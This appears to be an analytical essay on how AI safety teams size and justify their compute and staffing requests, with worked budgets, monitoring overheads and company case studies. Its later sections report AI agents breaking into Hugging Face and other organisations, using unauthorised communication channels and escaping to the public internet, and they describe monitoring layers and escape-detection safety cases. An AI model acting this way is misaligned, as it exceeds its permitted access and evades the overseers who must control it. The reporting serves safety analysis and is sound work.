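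Robinson, a senior safety employee speaking under his own name, also said he could have stayed and fought for major changes to staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were too busy with their current projects. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* relays this from Business Insider, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* similarly reports that the pace made such a fight next to impossible. He didn't mention fear or an expected refusal. A team that is short of people has nobody to spare for arguing that it needs more, and leadership may take the lack of a request as a sign that the team can cope.

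David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, wrote in an essay quoted on the blog thezvi that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He told an interviewer that AI companies need redundancy like that of commercial aviation, where one tired mechanic's mistake doesn't cause a disaster, according to WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). That kind of staffing would be hard to defend in an ordinary budget round, because it means paying for a second check that almost always agrees with the first, which can look like slack to an executive looking for padding.

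OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, the company was also expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. It didn't discuss staffing in the statements that the press quoted.

Robinson would have seen at first hand how rushed the reports were, but not necessarily how many chips the alignment researchers had. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his team's job was to explain the models and their risks to outsiders. He also hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he says the decision to speak was entirely his own. Achiam, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, called him sober and thoughtful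 and said the core of his criticism was correct.

Robinson has also come closer than most former staff to describing resources as adequate. He said of alignment in a New York Times interview, "It's not that we haven't got the resources", and explained that the real obstacle was that nobody knows how to do it. This suggests that more chips alone wouldn't solve the problem. But he was talking about the field as a whole, and he didn't say that any team had received what it asked for. The OpenAI leaders who described "significant resources" for monitorability were the people who allocate them. Some safety staff may well have enough compute, but they have much less reason to tell a reporter than people who resign in protest do, so public testimony probably makes shortages look more common than they are.

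### What executives get to see

Leadership's view of a team's needs depends partly on routine reports, and AI companies reveal little about these. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate for researchers to publish about the risks of highly capable AI, and that this had a "chilling effect". OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo was describing publications, and it isn't known whether anyone edits reports to executives in the same way.

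A team can influence a decision by choosing which accurate number to report. Suppose it runs 1,000 tests in one quarter and finds 10 failures, then runs 3,000 in the next and finds 18. The number of failures has risen by 80%, but the failure rate has dropped from 1% to 0.6%. The team will be tempted to report the rise in failures if it wants a larger budget, or the drop in the rate if it fears looking obstructive. An executive would need both figures and would need to know whether the new tests were harder.

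A team can lose resources because of good results or greater efficiency. If monitoring finds nothing for three months, the models may be behaving well or the monitoring may be poor, but in either case leadership could see a chance to save chips. If a team halves the resources a test needs and leadership then halves the test's budget, the team gains nothing for its own work and loses its margin for error. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives teams a reason to hide savings.

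Rules on unspent budgets can also encourage waste. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017) that US federal agencies spent about five times as much on contracts in the last week of the financial year as in an average earlier week. The IT projects they bought that week were of lower quality. Unused chip time can't be saved for later, and if leadership also cuts the next budget of any team that leaves chips idle, the team will run experiments of little value to keep them busy. Its usage figures will then make it look as if it needs every chip. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it treats a team that uses less than its share.

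### Which error is likelier

Safety staff seem more likely to ask for too little when the work could delay a release or its results are hard to measure, because such requests are the most likely to look obstructive and the easiest to postpone when a team is busy. They seem more likely to ask for too much for routine work such as evaluations, where they have to submit a figure anyway and would be blamed for running out. The same team could do both, asking for a quarter more than it needs for its tests and never proposing the research that worries it most. This judgement is tentative because the experiments on asking for too much, though better controlled than the evidence on staying silent about needs, leave out most of what makes people in a company keep quiet. The evidence on silence comes mainly from former staff of one company and from older studies of a neighbouring field.

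Outsiders can't easily check whether safety teams ask for too much or too little, because budget requests are confidential and a request that nobody makes leaves no record even inside the company. Refusal rates, if a company published them, could mislead. Suppose a safety team has 100 useful ideas, proposes 80 and gets approval for 40. Discouraged, it proposes only the 40 ideas it thinks leadership will like the next year, and leadership approves 30. The refusal rate has fallen from 50% to 25%, but the team has ten fewer projects. The share of a request that leadership grants can also mislead. If a team needs 100 chips, asks for 125 and gets 100, its request appears to have been cut by 20%. If the same team asks for 60 and gets 60, it appears fully funded even though it is 40 chips short. To discover that shortfall, someone would have to ask the team what it would have requested if it had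 expected a fair hearing.

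## How can a team estimate its needs without seeing the whole budget?

A safety team that can't see the company's total budget can work out what its own tasks require. It lists the tasks, estimates how often it will do each one, multiplies by the compute needed each time, and adds staff time. The estimate doesn't depend on how many chips the company has, and leadership can correct one figure, such as the number of planned releases, without throwing out the rest.

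### Tasks, volumes and unit costs

The amount of evaluation work depends on how many models the company releases, and the amount of checking during training depends on the number of training runs. Monitoring work depends on how much activity the team has to watch, which it can measure in chip-hours or in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Research work depends on the number and size of the experiments.

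A team can take most unit costs from its own records, but the last round of evaluations is only a rough guide to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of test tasks that the company tracks from one model generation to the next. A newer model may detect that a test environment is artificial when its predecessor did not, so staff have to keep making the tests more realistic. A team that budgets only for rerunning last year's tests will leave out the staff time needed to update them.

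The number of test runs a team needs depends on how rare a failure it wants to catch. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the team needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, it needs about 3,000. At two chip-hours a run, looking for the rarer failure takes 6,000 chip-hours per model instead of 600. Leadership should have a say in how rare a failure is worth catching, so a request should state how many chip-hours each option would take.

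### What the 20% for monitoring covers

Monitoring has the clearest public figure for how much compute a unit of work needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting it in training. At the time, OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and whenever its Astra model used tools.

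The 20% figure therefore applies to only part of OpenAI's compute. The company didn't disclose how much of its total it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored inference were a tenth of the total, monitoring would add 2% to the total. The overhead can be below 20% even within one monitored training run. Suppose a run uses 70 units of compute to generate the model's attempts at tasks and 30 to adjust the model afterwards. Monitoring the attempts takes 14 units, which adds 14% to the run.

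OpenAI says monitoring overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. One likely reason is that the system works in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The early layers use little compute and the later ones more, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). A random 5% of the activity that the first layer doesn't flag also goes to the second. The overhead therefore depends on how much activity the first layer passes on. In an invented example, the first layer uses 2 units of compute for every 100 it monitors, and later review uses as much compute as the activity it covers. If the first layer passes on 18% of activity, the overhead is 20%. If a new model sets off more alarms and the first layer passes on 30%, the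 overhead is 32%.

The amount of monitored activity can also grow. Diario TI reports that by the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and most work with models it considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. A team that had asked for a fixed number of chips in August could have run short by November, even if it had the rate right.

Other teams' budgets may cover some of the costs of monitoring. In a study of how well outsiders can follow a model's written reasoning, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but uses more inference compute. If a company chooses the smaller model, the extra compute belongs in the estimate, even if another team pays for it.

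A team also needs people to answer alerts. OpenAI's highest-priority alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. The team needs the same number of people for two alerts a week as for twenty, so this staffing need doesn't scale with compute.

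### A worked budget

A hypothetical company has 1,000 units of compute, each a fixed block of chips running for a year. It monitors 300 of those units and plans four releases, and its safety team wants to run 80 experiments.

| Task | Volume | Compute for each | Compute needed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 300 units monitored | 0.2 | 60 | 8 |
| Evaluations | 4 releases | 5 | 20 | 12 |
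| Research | 80 experiments | 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | | | 120 | 30 |

The table puts safety's needs at 120 units, or 12% of the company's compute, but the team is unsure of every volume and rate in it. Suppose monitoring could take between 0.15 and 0.3 units for each unit monitored, the company could release between four and seven models, and research could need between 20 and 60 units. Adding up the low figures gives 85 units, and adding up the high ones gives 185. All three are unlikely to be high at once. If they are independent, the team can square each one's distance from the central figure, add the squares and take the square root, which gives a range of about 95 to 160. However, a busy year may well bring both more releases and more monitored activity, so the real range is probably somewhat wider. The team can turn this range into a tiered request, provided the lowest tier is still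 enough to do something useful.

An annual average also doesn't show the peaks. Evaluating each release takes the equivalent of 5 units of compute running for a year, so a team with one month to finish needs 60 units during that month. Two releases in the same month would need 120, as much as the team's average for all its work. With a constant 20 units for evaluations, the team would take three months to evaluate each model. The request should therefore state when the team needs the chips as well as how many.

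Evaluations and monitoring belong on a separate line of the request from research. Evaluations have to finish before a release, and monitoring has to keep pace with the activity it covers, so leadership can see that refusing them means a later release, a narrower test or an unmonitored model. Research has no deadline and may produce no results, so if the request is one lump sum, any shortage comes out of research. In the table, evaluations and monitoring together take 80 units and research takes 40. Suppose leadership grants all 120 units and the monitored activity then doubles. Monitoring now needs 120 units and evaluations need 20, so research gets nothing and the team is still 20 units short.

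### A request written as a rule

If monitored activity doubles from 300 units to 600, monitoring takes 120 units instead of 60, and the total need rises from 120 to 180. The team can plan for this by asking for 60 units plus 0.2 units for each unit of monitored activity. The next table compares that rule with a fixed grant of 120 units and a fixed share of 12%.

| Company's compute | Monitored | Safety team needs | Fixed grant | 12% share | Rule |
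|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 120 | 120 | 180 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 180 | 120 | 240 | 180 |

The fixed grant falls short whenever monitored activity grows. The 12% share is too small if the company monitors more of its existing chips, and too large if the company doubles its chips while monitored activity grows more slowly. The rule matches the need in every row because it doesn't depend on the company's total, so a team can use it without knowing that total or how fast it is growing.

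Leadership can calculate the total from its own plans, so the team doesn't have to forecast the monitored activity. The monitoring system can also record how much activity it has covered. If monitoring adds 20%, for example, an executive who wants to run 100 units of monitored work can see that it will take 120.

The rule depends on the 0.2 rate, which could be wrong from the start or change with the next model. If the rate is really 0.3 and the company monitors 600 units, the team will be 60 units short. The request should therefore set a date for measuring the rate again. It should also list the activity the rule covers, because the company could otherwise reduce the team's allocation by deciding to monitor less. Evaluations can have a similar rule, such as 5 units per release, so the team doesn't have to guess whether the company is planning four models or seven. Research has no comparable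 quantity to base a rule on, so the 40 units remain a judgement.

### Rough totals from outside

A team may still want to estimate the company's total compute, for example to judge whether its request will look large to leadership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how outsiders can do this. For OpenAI, Epoch starts from the electrical power the company has disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and uses Nvidia's sales to infer which chips that power was running. It also makes a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. For the end of 2025, the two methods give similar results, 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100 equivalents. For a year earlier, the results are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

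The evidence on other companies is weaker. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power, although it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year, or a mistake in the memo could explain the difference. For Google DeepMind, Epoch estimates Google's total compute and then the share DeepMind uses, which it puts at 46%, with a range of 32% to 67%. Epoch says this involves "significant guesswork".

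The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates of each company's compute for December 2025, with ranges that Epoch considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. The last column shows what share a hypothetical safety team with 30,000 H100 equivalents would have.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share held by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7% (1.4–2.4%) |
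| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.9% (1.2–3.0%) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.5% (1.7–3.6%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.0% (1.8–5.0%) |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4.9% (4.3–5.4%) |

From these ranges, a team can tell whether it is asking for 2% or 20% of the company's compute, but at most of these companies it can't tell 2% from 3%. The ranges also leave out some uncertainty about what counts as a company's compute. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, and counting those could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%.

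Outside estimates of a company's compute go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Outside estimates also don't show how many chips other teams have already claimed. A team can use an outside total to check that its request is a sensible size, but it should still base the request on its tasks.

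### Chips in place of people

The invented budget is for 30 people and 120 units of compute, but a team might be able to hire fewer people and use AI agents for some of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on one kind of safety research. The study, from Anthropic's fellows programme, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models.

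They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure. These were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is reading), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up, had a monitoring program check its code, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent shared it with the other four so they could build on it.

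Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged over several tests in a way that penalised neglecting any of them. They also hid one test for each failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

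For comparison, 28 human researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The agents could test an idea, see the score and try again, while the human ideas were not revised. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because the scores are noisy, the best of so many is partly luck. The headline numbers make the agents' lead look larger still, because the human figure is an average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed an average of 20%. According to the same announcement, the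 agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than the 28.

The cost difference between agents and human researchers is large enough to matter. Chen and colleagues estimate that each agent's use of Claude costs about $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, while one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. Renting chips for 150 half-hour training runs would add perhaps $120 at the 2025 prices that Epoch AI cites. None of these figures includes the time people spent building the system and choosing the tests.

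Much of the human work happened during that time. Before accepting a test, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. They also had to decide what damage to a model's other abilities would rule out a method, and their check was loose. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every method still passed, because the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A company would want someone to notice this before using such a method on a product.

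Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model close to a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores, so the two versions may differ more in actual use.

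Agents did much worse on research without a ready-made score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders knew an AI had produced the work, and two papers is a very small sample. Still, a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

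More compute wouldn't have saved those projects, because the agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and responded to criticism by adding caveats. A safety team can therefore plan to replace some staff time with compute where a trustworthy test already exists. It still needs people to invent tests and to work on problems that have none.

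Hiring people can also increase the need for compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 a year per person, not counting compute for experiments. The top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its prices, but a team that asks for ten researchers without compute for their agents may be leaving out a large part of what it needs.

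### What still holds the work up

Agents can produce results faster than people can check them. If agents propose 150 methods in two days and each takes a researcher two hours to review, the review takes 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. Reviewing only the five highest-scoring methods would take ten hours, but the team would then be relying on the scores to find the right five. People also have to step in while agents work. OpenAI found that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues note that thorough grading takes experts days, which is why they studied only two papers, both of which were rejected.

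With many agents to plan experiments, a team still needs chips to run them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine having 900 times as much mental labour for improving AI. Their answers suggested that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. The interviews were about making AI more capable and predate the agents described above, but safety experiments run on the same chips.

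Access to new models can matter more than compute or staff. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August 2026, a significant number of workloads stopped until engineers could move them to a safer environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI, and about 85% of the difference went to other models. If a team can't use its chips because it lacks access to a model, the chips will probably go to someone else within days, and the team may have trouble getting them back.

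Late access also increases the number of chips a team needs for the same work. Suppose a round of evaluations takes four weeks on 60 chips, and the team receives the model two weeks before release. The team then needs 120 chips, and that is enough only if all the tests can run in parallel. If one test takes three weeks however many chips are available, it can't be finished before release. A request can therefore state the date by which the team needs the model, alongside the number of chips.

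### When nobody knows how much is enough

The procedure works for monitoring and evaluations because someone can count what they involve. It doesn't work for a question such as how to tell whether a very capable model is hiding its aims, because nobody knows how many experiments an answer would take, or whether current kinds of experiment could provide one. The 40 units for research in the invented budget are what the team thinks it could use well in a year, not an estimate of what such a problem needs.

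A small trial can be worth running even when the whole project isn't. Suppose a line of research would take 40 units and has a 20% chance of producing a result that leadership values at 150 units. The average value is 30 units, so a sensible leader would refuse. Now suppose a trial that takes 2 units would reveal whether the idea works. Leadership would commit the other 40 units only if it does, and would gain 20 units on average after subtracting the 2 used by the trial. Real trials are sometimes wrong, but if this one gave a positive result for 80% of ideas that work and 10% of ideas that don't, the average gain would still be about 12 units.

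A trial can inform the next request only if the team writes down beforehand what it will spend, when it will stop, who will judge the result and which results would justify asking for more. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues met most of these conditions, with a fixed budget, a deadline and judges who knew the question well. The unspent money also showed that a bigger budget was unlikely to help. In August, OpenAI used a similar sequence for a much larger decision. It kept its biggest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

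Small trials can mislead when a problem appears only at scale. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip, but they warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that observing them may take many long runs. If a failure occurs once in 100 runs and each run takes three days on one chip, a team needs about 300 runs, or 900 chip-days, for a good chance of seeing it. A trial with 50 chip-days would include about 16 runs and would miss the failure roughly 85% of the time. The team could do this calculation before the trial and tell leadership that finding no failures would be only weak evidence of safety. But the calculation requires an estimate of how often the failure occurs, which teams often can't make for the problems that worry safety researchers most.

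## What persuades leaders to grant a request?

Even if a leader can't check how many chips a safety team needs, they can judge the reason the team gives. The table compares six such reasons.

| Ground for the request | What leadership can check | How the argument can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A safety threshold blocks release until the work is done | Test results and the wording of the company's policy | The results are ambiguous, or leadership changes the policy |
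| A safety case has a named gap | Whether the evidence supports each claim | The danger lies outside the case |
| An incident has happened | Logs of what went wrong | Resources go to preventing a repeat, and interest fades |
| The work avoids an expected loss | The arithmetic and some of the costs | The probability is a guess |
| The work improves a product | Sales, complaints and running costs | Research with no commercial use gets nothing |
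| The work attracts staff or customers | Job offers refused, contracts lost | Leaders favour safety work that outsiders can see |

A threshold has an advantage over the other grounds because leadership has agreed in advance what should follow from a given test result.

### How a threshold changes the request

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

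In an ordinary budget round, a safety team has to convince executives that its work is worth more than other uses of the same chips. Once a model crosses a threshold, executives can't release it until the safeguards are ready, so they have their own reason to want the work finished. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day, and the remaining safeguards would take 40 days on the team's present chips or 15 days on twice as many. The extra chips would bring the release forward by 25 days, which is worth $125 million, so an executive could approve the request without having any opinion about catastrophic risk.

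Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked in a similar way when the company was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help people make biological weapons. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for such weapons, but no more reliably or in more detail than an internet search. An ASL-3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge, so the policy required filters for dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft. If Anthropic couldn't provide these safeguards at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

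Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own models. He still told the staff to take the time they needed, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The threshold didn't require Amodei to wait, since nobody had shown that the model crossed it, but because of it everyone knew what the tests had to determine and what would happen if the model had crossed it. Three months later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. A safety team is in a much better position when doubt is enough to delay a release, because it doesn't have to prove the danger first.

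A threshold only helps with the work it covers. A team that wants to study whether models conceal their aims will get little from a rule about biological weapons, and may lose researchers to work on the safeguards the rule requires. Thresholds also give executives a reason to dispute test results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides whether to accept it, with oversight from a board committee.

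A safety case gives leadership something to check even when no threshold applies. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company claims that its monitor will catch an agent trying to leave a test environment. Its evidence is that the monitor caught 95 of 100 staged attempts, all by agents working alone. A safety team can point out that nobody has tested agents working together and ask for the compute to run that test. An executive can see this gap in the evidence far more easily than they can judge a general request for better monitoring.

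Leadership can also respond by narrowing the claim, for example by permitting only single agents, which may be a sensible way to save chips. A more serious weakness is that a team can only name a gap in a safety case if someone has thought of the danger. The search for gaps also has no natural end, so a team that finds a new one every quarter may begin to look as if it is padding its requests.

### What version 3.0 took away

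Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under version 3.0 the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful set the pace, and those who stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also said its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. They could sometimes show that a model was not dangerous, but they couldn't establish that a model was dangerous when it did well on them. Governments had acted more slowly than the company expected when it wrote the first version in 2023, and some security measures planned for later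 models might be impossible without their help.

The argument about competitors is partly reasonable. A threshold that would make a company stop for years while its rivals continued was probably never credible, and executives who expect to break a rule may start to interpret its tests leniently. But every competitor can make the same argument. OpenAI's framework already let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change publicly and judged that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

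The change shifts the argument to a subject the safety team knows less about. Under the old rule, the team had to show that a model had reached a certain level and that a safeguard was missing, and it knew both first-hand. Under the new rule, leadership can accept both points and reply that rivals are too close. The team has no good way to dispute that, because executives know more about competitors and the size of the lead is partly a matter of opinion.

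Version 3.0 gave safety teams another argument in return. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and regular Risk Reports, which explain its models' risks and how it deals with them. A team that needs 50 engineers to meet a published goal can point out that the company will have to explain any failure to meet it. This argument is weaker than the power to block a release, since leadership may prefer some embarrassment to a delay, but it can support work that no threshold covers.

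### The breach of Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 test how much an incident affects leaders' decisions. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations, and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The models were running with reduced safeguards and communicated through channels they weren't authorised to use.

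OpenAI responded quickly. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that an OpenAI speaker at the Black Hat security conference said "numerous teams are dropping everything" to get better at detecting and preventing such incidents. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks, and extended its monitoring.

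Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In the interview, published on 30 September, he said OpenAI now monitored all training runs, not just released models. He described the known breaches as accidents from one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and flawed test procedures that OpenAI had since dropped.

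This shift is large. By Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, 5 to 10% would equal 87,000 to 174,000 H100 chips. That is roughly four to eight times a fifth of the company's estimated 2023 capacity, the share it pledged to the Superalignment team. But monitoring could account for all of it. At an overhead of 20%, monitoring a quarter of the company's compute would take 5% of the total, and monitoring half would take 10%. Researchers studying how to make a model trustworthy in the first place may therefore have received none of the shifted compute. Chen's figure also describes a change in compute, so it can't be compared with the total share that Anthropic reported using for safety, which was 6% of its R&D compute.

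The New York Times reported that some OpenAI employees warned executives, including Greg Brockman, months before the breach that the company wasn't monitoring its models properly during training. *Media Monitor* includes this in its summary of the interview, along with a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI recognised the need to move faster and was making significant changes.

The warning and the breach concerned the same weakness, at the same company and under largely the same leaders. If the Times report is right, the information staff already had led to a far smaller response than the breach did. This is the best evidence from any AI company that incidents persuade leaders when arguments don't. It would be stronger if the warnings were public, because an employee who says monitoring is poor has not necessarily asked for 100,000 chips. Executives may also have started improvements in the spring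 that were too slow to help.

David Robinson made a broader version of the same criticism when he resigned. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the company fixed problems only when they emerged, which he thought made failures practically certain. A company that waits for incidents will also learn little about dangers that are disastrous the first time they occur.

Using incidents to justify a budget has other drawbacks. Leaders can read the logs and see exactly what failed, so they tend to fund work that would have prevented that failure. If some of the teams "dropping everything" at OpenAI were safety teams, they may have dropped other safety work. Incidents also help requests for headcount less than requests for chips, because the shock may have worn off by the time a new position needs approval.

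It is too early to know whether OpenAI's shift will last. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasted and how strong it was would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment, according to The Next Web. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and was absorbing the cost of monitoring instead of charging customers for it. In late September it paused training of its latest models again, after agents reached the public internet when they weren't supposed to. This was the first such escape since OpenAI had taken preventive measures, and it may have renewed the pressure from the first incident as that pressure was fading.

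### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also had an incident that summer. On 30 July, after staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, it announced that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and temporarily slowed some development.

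A larger change followed on 30 November, when Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. (The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for pre-training, reinforcement learning and running its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

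The number is substantial compared with Glass.ai's rough count of 119 Anthropic safety staff in March. The people also came from the teams that make models more capable, so capability work lost staff. New hires would have enlarged the safety teams without setting back product plans in this way.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage in which Amodei explains the delay. He wrote that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic had "proactively" decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for training its next generation of models than it had at the time. If his account is accurate, an AI company moved a large number of people and gave up six weeks without an incident forcing it to.

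The statement rules out a breach as the direct cause, but the summer's incidents, including Anthropic's own, may still have affected what standard the company considered high enough. Amodei also described something very like a threshold, since training was to wait until safety and security reached a certain level. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. So nine months after removing its policy's general condition for proceeding, the company set itself a new one. But a safety team couldn't have relied on this condition when planning its budget, because leadership chose it and can judge for itself whether the company has met it.

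One reader on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and been about to spend the compute on the next stage of their training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower could easily expose a fake pause. The staff moves are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, particularly if the people are still in their new jobs in the spring.

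### Other reasons for the change

Several other pressures on both companies grew at the same time, and any of them could have made leaders more willing to fund safety work.

New capability results are a plausible cause of both OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay. OpenAI said in its August account that "rapid progress in our internal research" had added urgency to its work on safeguards. The account's title refers to "cyber-critical capabilities", so the Preparedness Framework's upper threshold was probably also part of the reason for the pause. At Anthropic, METR examined internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published this only weeks before the delay became public, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*,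 but Anthropic's leaders presumably had a good idea of their own progress long before. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond, so he was worried about the pace before the July breaches came to light.

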